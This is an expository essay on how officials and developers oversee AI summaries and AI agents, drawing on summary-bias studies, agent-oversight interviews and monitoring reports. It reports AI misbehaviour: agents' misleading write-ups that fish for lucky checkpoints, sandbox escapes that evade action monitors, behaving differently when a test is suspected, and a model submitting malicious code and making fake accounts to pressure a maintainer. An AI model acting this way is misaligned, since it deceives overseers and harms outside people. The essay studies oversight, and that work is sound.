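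In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020), Botvinik-Nezer, Schonberg and colleagues gave 70 teams brain scans of 108 people deciding whether to accept gambles. Each team had to say yes or no to nine hypotheses about activity in particular parts of the brain. No two teams processed the scans the same way. For one hypothesis, 84% of teams said yes. For three others, about 6% did, and for the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did. On average, a fifth of the teams disagreed with the majority.

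The disagreement came partly from the format of the answers. Many teams that gave opposite answers had produced similar maps of brain activity but drew the line between "active" and "not active" in different places. Someone who saw the maps would have found the teams closer to agreement than someone who saw only their verdicts. An overseer who asks an engineer whether a dam is safe should therefore also ask how close the engineer came to the opposite answer.

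Medicine has the same problem, though red cards and brain scans may be unusually open to interpretation. Sensible Medicine's *The Value of Reanalysis of a Clinical Trial* mentions work by Dena Zeraatkar, who found thousands of ways to analyse data from observational studies, where researchers record what people do without assigning treatments. The same data gave a positive or negative result depending on the choices made. A randomised trial with a plan written beforehand leaves fewer choices open.

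Raw data is still useful. If the official had received only one team's report on the red cards, she could not have known that other competent analysts would reach a different figure. Giving the data to several teams shows how much of a conclusion depends on the analyst, which a single interpreter, human or AI, cannot show. But a supplier of data can also exploit the variation between results. For example, an AI system trying to get a plan approved could run the analysis in many ways, truthfully report the most favourable result and attach all the data.

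### Time, skill, motive and power

The people in these cases differed in what they had besides the records.

| Readers | Time | Skill | Motive | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | Little for each company | High among specialists | Profit | Could sell at once |
| Senators | About ten days, with other work | Few were weapons experts | Mixed | A vote on the war |
| Pentagon policy group | Months | Intelligence training | Superiors suspected a link | Briefed the secretary of defense |
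| Senate committee staff | Twelve months | Many were former analysts | To find the source of a failure | None over a war already under way |
| Reactor operators | Minutes to hours | Licensed, but untrained for this fault | Their own safety | Could close the valve |
| Study 329 team | About 1,000 hours on the case forms | Medical and statistical | To correct a paper they distrusted | Could only publish |

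Senators and operators could have changed the outcome, but the senators had little time and the operators didn't understand the fault. The committee staff and the Study 329 team had the time and skill to find what was wrong, but the staff did so after the war had begun, and the team did so after doctors had been prescribing the drug for years. The obvious way for an organisation to combine time, skill and authority is to have a skilled reader start early and report to the person who decides. The Senate could have done this, because aides with security clearances also had access to the estimate.

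The Pentagon group is a warning about how to set that up. It had time, training and direct access to senior officials, but no reason to look as hard for evidence against a link as for evidence of one. The official could ask one engineer to make the best case against the reservoir plan and another to defend it, and give both the same boxes. She would have to pay two salaries and still judge between the two cases.

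The reactor operators were in danger themselves, and the investors had large sums to gain, so both had better incentives to read the evidence correctly than most officials ever will. Those incentives alone helped surprisingly little. The operators needed a different idea of what was wrong, and the investors needed a way to see what had changed since last year. More raw data would not have provided either.

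These cases can't show how often access to records fails or succeeds. Iraq and Three Mile Island became famous because they ended badly, and people don't hold inquiries into unread estimates that turn out to be right. Researchers picked Study 329 because they already believed that its published report was wrong. The server logs for company filings are more representative because they cover all companies, but they measure how often people read the filings, not how often a reader would have found something serious.

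To learn that, someone would have to pick decisions at random, including ones that seem to have gone well, and give a capable team the complete file on each. If each file took as long to read as all of Study 329's case forms, a hundred decisions would take one person about 150 years.

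## Tests of AI summaries as a source of influence

An AI system could read a hundred files of that size and no person could, so the official will be tempted to have a second AI read the forty boxes for her. If she reads only its summary, the second AI determines what she sees, as the first did. Researchers have measured how far AI summaries depart from their sources and, less often, how readers respond to them.

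### What a summarizer controls

If one of the boxes contains an inspection report on a leaking dam, the second AI may never retrieve it, because it searched for "leak" and the engineer wrote "seepage". It may retrieve the report but leave it out of the summary. It may put the leak on the last page, after the power revenues, or give the leak half a line and the revenues three paragraphs. Or it may change the wording, so that "no movement at the time of the visit" becomes "the dam is stable". Only the changed wording gives her a sentence in the summary that she could check against the report and find unsupported.

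The data processing inequality sets a limit on what she can recover. Let W be the condition of the dams, X the files and S the summary. If the AI writes the summary from the files alone, then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; X)

where I is mutual information. The same rule applies to anything she then does with the summary, such as rereading it or giving it to a third AI. Someone who sees only the summary can learn nothing about the world that the summary doesn't carry. If a sound dam and a cracked one would lead to the same four pages, those pages can't help her tell them apart.

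A language model also draws on its training, so its summary can include facts about a dam that aren't in the boxes, such as that gates of this type tend to jam. X then has to include what the model learned in training. An omission can be informative too. If she knows that the AI always reports a failed inspection, a summary that mentions none is good news. If she doesn't know what the AI usually reports, the omission may tell her very little.

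Of the 10,000 release orders in the attention models, 100 are bad, and at k = 5 she approves 32 of those when she reads the files herself. Suppose an AI reader flags 67 of the bad orders, never flags a good one and gives all the others a clean summary. Among the 9,933 orders with clean summaries, 33 are bad, or 1 in 301. She stops reading when fewer than 1 in 297 are bad, so she approves them all, including the 33 bad ones.

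She saves a great deal of effort and no longer blocks about 300 good orders by mistake. But 33 bad orders go through instead of 32, so the people below the dam are no safer. An AI that flagged fewer than 67 bad orders would leave that number about the same, because she would do some reading herself. Those people benefit only if the AI finds clearly more than two-thirds of the bad orders. The AI's omissions now determine which bad orders go through, whereas before, her own lapses did.

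### Error and steering

An AI summary steers the reader if its departures from the source mostly favour the same decision. Random errors, such as overstating some risks and understating others, don't push the reader towards any particular decision, and comparing the summary with a second one will often reveal them. Steering can be unintentional, because training can produce a bias that nobody planned. Repeating the summary won't reveal a bias that every run shares, so someone has to compare many summaries with their sources and count the departures in each direction.

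AI can steer people without making false statements, though false statements help. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), 3,996 Americans talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. Models that were free to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Participants rated the models that argued for the conspiracy as more informative than those that argued against it. Telling the models to give only accurate information sharply reduced their ability to mislead.

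That instruction would probably help the official less. Most conspiracy theories have few true facts in their favour, but a reservoir plan has many true points for and against it, and an AI can steer her by choosing which ones to mention.

### Scientific summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, counted how often AI summaries drew broader or narrower conclusions than the original texts. Ten models wrote 4,900 summaries of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. A conclusion counted as broad if it dropped the limits on whom a result applied to, put the result in the present tense or recommended an action. For example, one abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama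 3.3's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients.

Of the 100 medical abstracts, 80 had cautious conclusions and 20 had broad ones. The table, calculated from Peters and Chin-Yee's counts, shows how many of each the models changed.

| Model | Cautious made broad, of 80 | Broad made cautious, of 20 | Cautious made broad when told to avoid inaccuracies, of 80 |
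|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 (89%) | 2 (10%) | 73 (91%) |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 (60%) | 3 (15%) | 61 (76%) |
| DeepSeek | 29 (36%) | 3 (15%) | 67 (84%) |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 (33%) | 5 (25%) | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 (28%) | 2 (10%) | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 (18%) | 3 (15%) | 8 (10%) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed cautious and broad conclusions at similar rates, which looks like ordinary error. Llama 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o strongly favored broad conclusions, although nobody had asked them to promote anything. Telling four models not to introduce inaccuracies made this bias worse in three of them. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the people who rate answers during training prefer confident ones, but they didn't test this.

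The researchers also compared AI summaries of the 100 full articles with summaries that specialists had written for other doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times higher in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek than in the specialists' summaries. At that ratio, if 25% of the specialists' summaries had drawn broad conclusions, about 62% of the AI summaries would have done so. The specialists' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles.

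All of these models are now old, and current ones may lean less or in another direction. Some of the broad conclusions were probably justified, since the researchers checked only whether a summary went beyond its source. But an inspection report is full of limits on what the engineer saw and when, and many of the models removed limits like these. People also remove hedges when they summarize, as the staff who condensed the Iraq estimate did.

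### Tone and purchases

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 Amazon reviews. Another model labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases. In 5.94% of cases, the summary was noticeably closer to the opening third of the text than to the middle.

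Most of the changes in tone look more like error than steering. In the news interviews, all four models turned some neutral texts negative and a somewhat larger number of negative texts neutral. For every model, less than 3% of summaries completely reversed the tone, from positive to negative or the other way round. The labels are also crude. In one of the paper's examples, a customer lists a tablet's good and bad points and then returns it in disappointment. The summary covers the main complaints and the return, but it counts as a distortion because the labelling model classified the review as neutral and the summary as negative.

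The published version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), added an experiment on readers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Summary readers said they would buy the product 84% of the time, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. The difference is 32 percentage points, though the university describes summary readers as 32% more likely to buy.

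The researchers had picked reviews whose tone the AI had changed drastically, so the figure measures the effect of an unusually bad summary. If 2% of summaries were that bad and the rest had no effect, the average shift would be less than 1 percentage point. That average is reassuring if the AI makes mistakes at random, but much less so if it is trying to influence decisions, because it could summarize routine orders accurately and distort only the summaries of the few it is most trying to get approved.

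Alessa and colleagues tried 18 technical fixes and found that each involved trade-offs. With one version of Llama, making negative words less likely reduced changes in the tone of product reviews from 14.5% to 13.6%, but the share of summaries that favoured the opening of the text rose from 7.0% to 18.4%. Larger collections of news summaries show a similar problem with framing, the use of emphasis and omission to suggest an interpretation. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared 27 summarization models and often found more framing in their summaries than in human-written ones, particularly on science and public health.

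People who supply the documents can also influence the summary. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give fake reviews too much weight because the system looks for common themes and fake reviews resemble one another. An AI reader doesn't tire, which removes one danger of being flooded with padded files. But if it treats repetition as a sign of importance, a supplier could still bury the leak under forty similar reports on sound structures, and so influence what the official reads even though her second AI is honest.

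### News answers and sources nobody opens

Retrieval can go wrong before summarizing begins. For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. According to the EBU's press release (2025), 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had missing, misleading or wrong sources, and 20% had major errors of fact, including invented details and outdated information.

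According to the EBU and BBC, 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with under 25% for each of the other assistants. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the share of answers to questions about BBC news with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier BBC test to 37% in this one. Broadcasters lose visitors when people get their news from AI, which may have made them strict judges. Their error counts don't show whether the errors favoured any side.

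A wrong source matters most if someone opens it. For *Google users are less likely to click on links*, the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made nearly 69,000 searches, according to The Decoder. They clicked a link inside the AI summary in about 1% of the searches that produced a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those searches and in 15% of searches without a summary. Google doesn't show summaries at random, so some of that gap may come from simple questions that need no further reading.

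If a million people read a public summary and 1% of them open a source, 10,000 people could notice a mistake and complain. An official is paid to check and should be more likely to open a source, but a briefing written for one official has only one reader who could notice a mistake.

### Several AI analysts and one dataset

Large amounts of raw data need to be analyzed as well as summarized. Human teams given the same data often reach different conclusions, and so do AI systems. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested only one data analysis task on one dataset, but found that even repeated runs of one model with identical settings gave different results. It recommends using many runs and models from at least two companies.

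In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, by Bertran and colleagues (2026), AI agents built on four models each received a dataset and a hypothesis. They chose how to clean the data, which factors to adjust for and what statistical method to use, then reported whether the data supported the hypothesis. *ForkSCOPE* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, summarizes the results. The conclusions varied about as much as those of human teams. The choice of model and its assigned persona (a character or point of view) shifted the results even among methodologically sound analyses. A separate AI review passed 86% of the reports.

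*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) tested steering more directly by giving agents personas with opposing prior beliefs. On questions from political science, public health, psychology and biology, the agents often drew opposite conclusions from the same data, partly because they tried different kinds of analysis. An auditor who checked one agent's work for mistakes might find none, because the persona influenced which defensible analysis the agent chose.

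A supplier can easily exploit this variation. Suppose one sound analysis in five favours its plan. If the supplier runs ten independent analyses and submits the most favourable, there is an 89% chance that the one it submits supports the plan. The official can prevent this by commissioning the ten analyses herself and insisting on seeing every result. On average, two of the ten would support the plan, and the disagreement would give her a reason to look further.

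### When an AI reports on its own work

An AI's summary is more likely to steer readers when it describes the AI's own work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test of whether AI agents could invent a training method as good as a recent human one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gains on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers accounted for its slower training. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

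Both write-ups made the work look better than it was. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. The best of ten equivalent runs is typically about one and a half standard deviations above the average. In its transcript, Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing and for some of the measurements, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described in detail mechanisms that did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work they drew on.

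Owen and Bye judged that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". They were misleading mainly because of what they omitted and emphasized, which is hard to catch by checking statements one at a time. Owen and Bye couldn't tell whether the agents were cheating deliberately, confused or behaving incoherently. The raw data was useful because the transcripts showed the agents recognizing that the repeats would inflate their scores. But checking each result required researchers who knew the field, and a summary should save that labour.

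### How far a summary might move a decision

Experiments on political persuasion have given very different estimates of AI's influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to one of three chatbots. The first covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second was unmodified. The third was unmodified until the end, when it held a single, openly persuasive conversation with the user. The covert arguments shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations over eight weeks, and the open conversation shifted it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points.

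This is good evidence against the idea that AI can easily change political views by slipping arguments into everyday conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues more broadly that the strong effects found in experiments haven't appeared in the real world.

Open persuasion by AI is powerful when people engage with it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with champion debaters, professional canvassers and others over 18,978 conversations and found the AI reliably more persuasive. After coaching, the human experts could match it only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, which suggests its advantage came from supplying more information.

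The users in the eight-week experiment on covert political argument already had a view, might rarely mention the subject and could hear about it elsewhere. The official has to read the briefing for her decision, may have no prior opinion of the plan and may have no other source. She also decides soon after reading, so the briefing's effect doesn't need to last.

A shift of 1 point could matter too, if it moves an estimate across the threshold for a decision. With the harms used earlier, an official who can't investigate further should block an order if the chance that it is bad exceeds 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. A summary that lowers her estimate from 5% to 4% would change her decision, but one that lowers it from 3% to 2% would not. The average shift in opinion is therefore a poor guide to how many decisions an AI could change, especially if the AI can tell which decisions are close.

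Readers may also be less guarded with a briefing, because it normally arrives as neutral information with no warning of persuasive intent. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its influence on all 60 British policy issues tested, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. The researchers had chosen issues on which AI had previously been unusually persuasive. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* describes research in which people looked up historical events, and bias in the ordinary answers affected their political opinions without any attempt to persuade them.

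None of these experiments involved an official with a legal duty and a file to sign. The shopping experiment comes closer in one respect, because people made a choice after reading a single summary, but a hypothetical headset purchase is very different from a decision about a dam. The official may read more carefully because more depends on her decision, but she may also defer more because she knows less about concrete than most shoppers know about headsets.

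### Whether influence only moves

A second AI that reads the files can reduce influence overall as well as move it to another system, depending on how much its omissions overlap with the first AI's. Suppose the planning system's briefing omits a serious fault in 30 cases out of 100, and a separate AI with the files also misses the fault in 30. If their omissions are unrelated, both miss it in 9 cases. If the second AI misses half of the faults the first omitted, both miss it in 15. If it misses all of them, both miss it in 30, and adding the second AI achieves nothing.

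A separate reader has no work of its own to make look good, which removes one reason for the kind of write-up Epoch AI found, but not the others. Many of the models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested exaggerated the conclusions of medical research they had taken no part in. Two copies of the same model would also be likely to omit similar things. In another of Epoch AI's tests, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), models preferred their own output to better human work. A model from a different company therefore seems the safer choice. However, Owen and Bye describe only write-ups by the agents that ran the experiments, so their results can't show how much a separate reader would have helped.

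The experiments with personas suggest that whoever writes the second AI's instructions can also affect the conclusion, even when the analysis is sound. If the ministry writes them, some of the influence passes to people who answer to the official, and she can read the instructions in a few minutes. She gains much less if the company that sells the planning system also supplies and configures the second AI.

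Fixed questions would further limit the AI's freedom. The official could require the same ten yes-or-no answers for every order, such as whether each spillway gate passed an inspection within the last year. Ten such answers allow at most 1,024 different reports, while a free summary can be written in countless ways. The AI can't hide an answer deep in a long report, and the official can compare this month's answers with last month's. Peters and Chin-Yee asked the models only for free summaries, so we can't tell from their results whether the models would have kept the limits they dropped if asked specific questions.

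A fixed question helps more when it leaves the AI less choice in how to answer. Bertran and colleagues gave every AI analyst the same hypothesis and made each one state whether the data supported it, yet the conclusions still varied widely because the analysts could choose their methods. An AI has much less choice in answering "Did gate 4 pass its last inspection?" than "Is the flood forecast reliable?" A list of ten questions also leaves out any danger that nobody thought to ask about. The official would need to ask an open question as well, which would give the AI back some control over what she sees.

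Linking each sentence to the passage behind it makes wording easier to check. Suppose a briefing has 40 linked sentences and she opens four links at random. If 12 of the sentences misrepresent their sources, she has a 78% chance of checking at least one of the 12. If only one does, her chance of checking it is 10%, and it may be the sentence about the leak. She also has to notice the mismatch. In the experiment with Wikipedia passages and AI explanations, having both didn't reliably protect people from a wrong explanation, although the passages came as a block of ten paragraphs and weren't linked to particular sentences.

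Links don't help her find omissions, because a fault the briefing leaves out has no sentence to link from. To find one, she has to start from the boxes, read some pages the AI didn't choose, and check whether the briefing covers what they contain.

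## Observation of people supervising AI agents

Programmers and scientists already give work to AI agents, which plan a task and carry it out by running other software. Users can usually open a detailed record of what the agent did. Researchers have begun to find out how much of that record users read.

### What an overseer can open

The record of an agent's work typically includes its plan, its chain of thought, the files it changed and its tool calls, which are instructions to other programs, such as a search or a command to delete a file. Programmers see changed files as a diff, which marks each line the agent added or removed. If several agents work together, the record also includes the messages between them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this material as dense, rapidly generated and spread across components that can change or disappear.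 The paper adds that an overseer may be unable to answer even simple-sounding questions from it, such as why the agent chose a particular tool.

Even a trivial task can leave a long record. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh describe a test of Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents. The system had to name the two cities farthest apart from west to east among the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words, which takes half an hour to read at about 240 words a minute. If each of the official's 10,000 release orders had a log that long, reading them all would take her about 5,000 hours, or nearly three working years.

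But she could check the two cities on a map in a few minutes without opening the log. The log is more useful when the answer is hard to check, or when a correct answer could have come from a bad method.

### Right numbers from a wrong method

Passi and Singh found a case of this kind during fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where a team tests how well coding agents do ordinary lab work. In one task, the agent had data from videos of fruit flies near a small light that switched on and off. It was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, and then average across the flies. Its results fell within the permitted margin of error, and the scientists at first thought it had succeeded. When they reviewed how it had worked, they discovered that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, one whose speed happened to be close to the group's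 average.

If three flies moved at 10, 14 and 18 millimetres a second, an agent that looked only at the second one would report the correct average of 14. With other flies, it might be far off. Similarly, an AI system that forecast inflows from one typical river gauge could be right all autumn and badly wrong when a storm hit the other valleys. The official couldn't discover that the system relied on one gauge by comparing the autumn forecasts with the actual inflows, but could see it in the record of the system's work.

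The scientists found the shortcut because evaluating agents was their job and they knew how to do the analysis. Someone with less time would need a quicker check, like one the same laboratory used for another task, in which an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, looked at a graph of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines don't rise and fall in turn, something has gone wrong.

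The graph takes seconds to read, but it doesn't show one of the errors that Ryo described. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. When this happens, the program still runs and the legs on the graph still alternate.

Passi and Singh want the companies that build agents to aim for "actionable, not exhaustive, transparency", or cues that let a user recognise a failure in time to intervene. The leg graph is a good example, but a cue reveals only the faults that affect it, as the shifted labels show. Whoever chooses the cues also gains some of a summarizer's influence over what the overseer notices. Passi and Singh partly guard against this by advising organisations to secure access to incident logs and the right to an independent assessment before adopting an agent.

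Passi and Singh chose the cases, all from one laboratory, because they were instructive. The cases show that such errors happen and can go unnoticed in a check of the results, but not how often.

### What developers read

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom used coding agents every day. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked, and most never made a point of looking at its chain of thought. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so it was easy to wait for the result.

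Many took shortcuts when they reviewed the result. Some treated the agent's plan as an accurate record of what it did. That would not have exposed the fruit-fly agent if its plan had included averaging over every fly. Some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. One developer gave two different agents the same task and trusted the answer more if they agreed, which helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

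Others deferred to the agent when they didn't know the subject. One developer had released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. The developer had full access to the code, read every line and thought "they looked legit", but could catch only errors that a beginner would recognise.

How much developers checked also depended on what the code was for. One developer read and approved every line of software that colleagues relied on, while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstrations. Reading was slow because the developers hadn't written the code themselves. One wanted to make a very small change, such as changing a font size, and spent quite a while working out how the code handled it. Whenever an agent corrected a mistake, developers felt they had to review everything again, because the agent might have changed something else.

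Mitchell and colleagues cite the finding about plans as evidence of how experienced developers oversee agents. It comes from these interviews, in which Dhanorkar and colleagues attribute the habit to five people. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. Samir Passi co-wrote all three works, so they don't confirm one another independently. The interviews also rely on what developers say they do, and people may underreport embarrassing shortcuts.

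### What approval rates can't show

Figures from Anthropic independently support the idea that people pay more attention to plans than to individual actions. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. In 62% of cases, users had at some time bypassed permission checks or told the program to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

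Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But a 97% approval rate doesn't show that anyone is tired or careless, because most requests are probably safe. Suppose 2 of 1,000 requests are dangerous. One user rejects those two and 28 others she doesn't want, while another rejects 30 at random. Both approve 97%, but the second has only about a 6% chance of stopping at least one dangerous request. The 39% figure is equally hard to interpret, because a user may reject a harmless plan if she prefers another approach.

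To measure vigilance, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew it was a study but not what it measured. In each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if approved. Testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

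One might hope that a person would catch what the automated check misses. Anthropic's counts allow a comparison.

| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Having them review the commands that the check let through would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. The testers and the check missed the same commands more often than chance would predict, perhaps because the commands the check missed looked less dangerous.

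The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so people may do better on real projects. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favour auto mode, which lets its agent work for longer without interruption. It reports a similar but smaller difference in real use. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval included a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm.

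### AI systems that read the records

The companies that develop the most advanced models have far more records than their staff could read. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual solution, in which one advanced AI system monitors another by reviewing its actions and written reasoning. When a monitor detects something worrying, it can trigger an automatic safeguard or a review by a person, as AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains.

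OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes several layers of monitoring inside the company. Probes first read the model's activations as it works, followed by an AI reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation before a human responds. The number of records that reach a person in such a system depends on how much each layer passes on. If each layer receives only what the previous one flagged, the first flags 5% of a million records, and each of the other three flags 10% of what it receives, a person gets 50 records, few enough to read in full.

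But a bad record reaches her only if every layer recognises it. If each layer recognises 90% of the bad records it receives, about a third never reach her, and she couldn't tell this from her 50 records. If she also read 300 records drawn at random from the million, she would have a check that doesn't depend on the layers.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring as of 21 July, when the company was still making changes.

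AISI used its own AI monitor to look for cheating in its tests of models. Its staff adjusted the monitor to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand. This kind of test covers only the sorts of cheating that people already know about. AISI treats the monitor's counts as minimum figures because the monitor may miss some cases.

### Whether the record stays informative

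A monitor or a person reading the record can find only what the agent's work leaves there. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

One reason is that models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. According to AISI figures in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A chain of thought could therefore leave out substantial reasoning, even if the model was not trying to hide it.

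Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave explicit instructions in these tests, so the results don't show how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

Records of actions don't fully make up for a less informative chain of thought. In another of AISI's experiments, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without the monitor raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed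 the most complicated actions.

Good behaviour in tests is also becoming harder to interpret. AISI found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its behaviour in tests is less reliable evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

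Suppose an evaluator reads 1,000 test runs and finds nothing wrong. By the sampling rule used earlier, she could say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 0.3%. But if the model wrote in 960 of those runs that it suspected a test, only the other 40 are evidence about ordinary use, and she can rule out only rates above about 7%. Even those 40 are doubtful evidence, because Mythos Preview often showed internal signs of suspecting a test without writing it down.

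A model can consider that it might be in a test and still act as it would have otherwise. When researchers edited o3's chain of thought, passages about being tested affected its behaviour, but it still took covert actions when those passages were present. Runs in which a model suspects a test are therefore weaker evidence, and evaluators would have to measure how much weaker for each model.

A model can also behave badly while suspecting that it is being tested. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model acted outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake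 accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then ran simulated versions of the test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

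A reader of the original chain of thought might have accepted the model's claim that its targets weren't real and concluded that it had made an honest mistake. Järviniemi and colleagues found reason to doubt that, and they recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An overseer who reads "this is probably a test" therefore shouldn't excuse bad behaviour that follows or be too impressed by good behaviour. The sentence is still useful as a warning, which she would lose if models stopped writing such thoughts down.

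### The value of unread records

The July incident is a good reason to keep full records, even if people normally read very few of them. AISI and Anthropic both analysed it and published their findings on the same day in October, so neither had to rely on the other's account. If AISI had kept only five of the 43 transcripts, chosen at random, it would have had a 71% chance of keeping at least one of the nine with unsanctioned actions, but only a 12% chance of keeping the worst one.

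Old records can also improve future checks. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents as well as simulated attacks. When it gave staff limited access to a model trained for long tasks, it saw new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests. Without a record of those failures, it would have had much less to build them from.

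When records exist, outsiders can also ask to see them. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. The reports are useful, but OpenAI chose which cases to include, and an outside body would need access to the logs to judge whether the six were typical. This is a reason to settle access in advance, as Passi and Singh recommend.

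The case for deterrence is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues worry that an agent could learn what its overseer is unlikely to inspect and misbehave only there. If the overseer kept everything and reviewed a random sample, no part of the record would be certain to go unread. But the transcripts of the July test didn't stop Mythos 5, either because it never considered who might read them or because the possibility of being read didn't matter to it. Records are more likely to deter people at the companies that build and use these systems, because they have reputations to lose.

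### Whether supervising erodes skill

All of this requires people who can still understand the records, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising an agent weakens that ability. As the agent takes over the work, the person gets less practice and loses track of the situation. Approving becomes routine, so the overseer is badly prepared for a rare failure. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this pattern in 1983 and called it an irony of automation.

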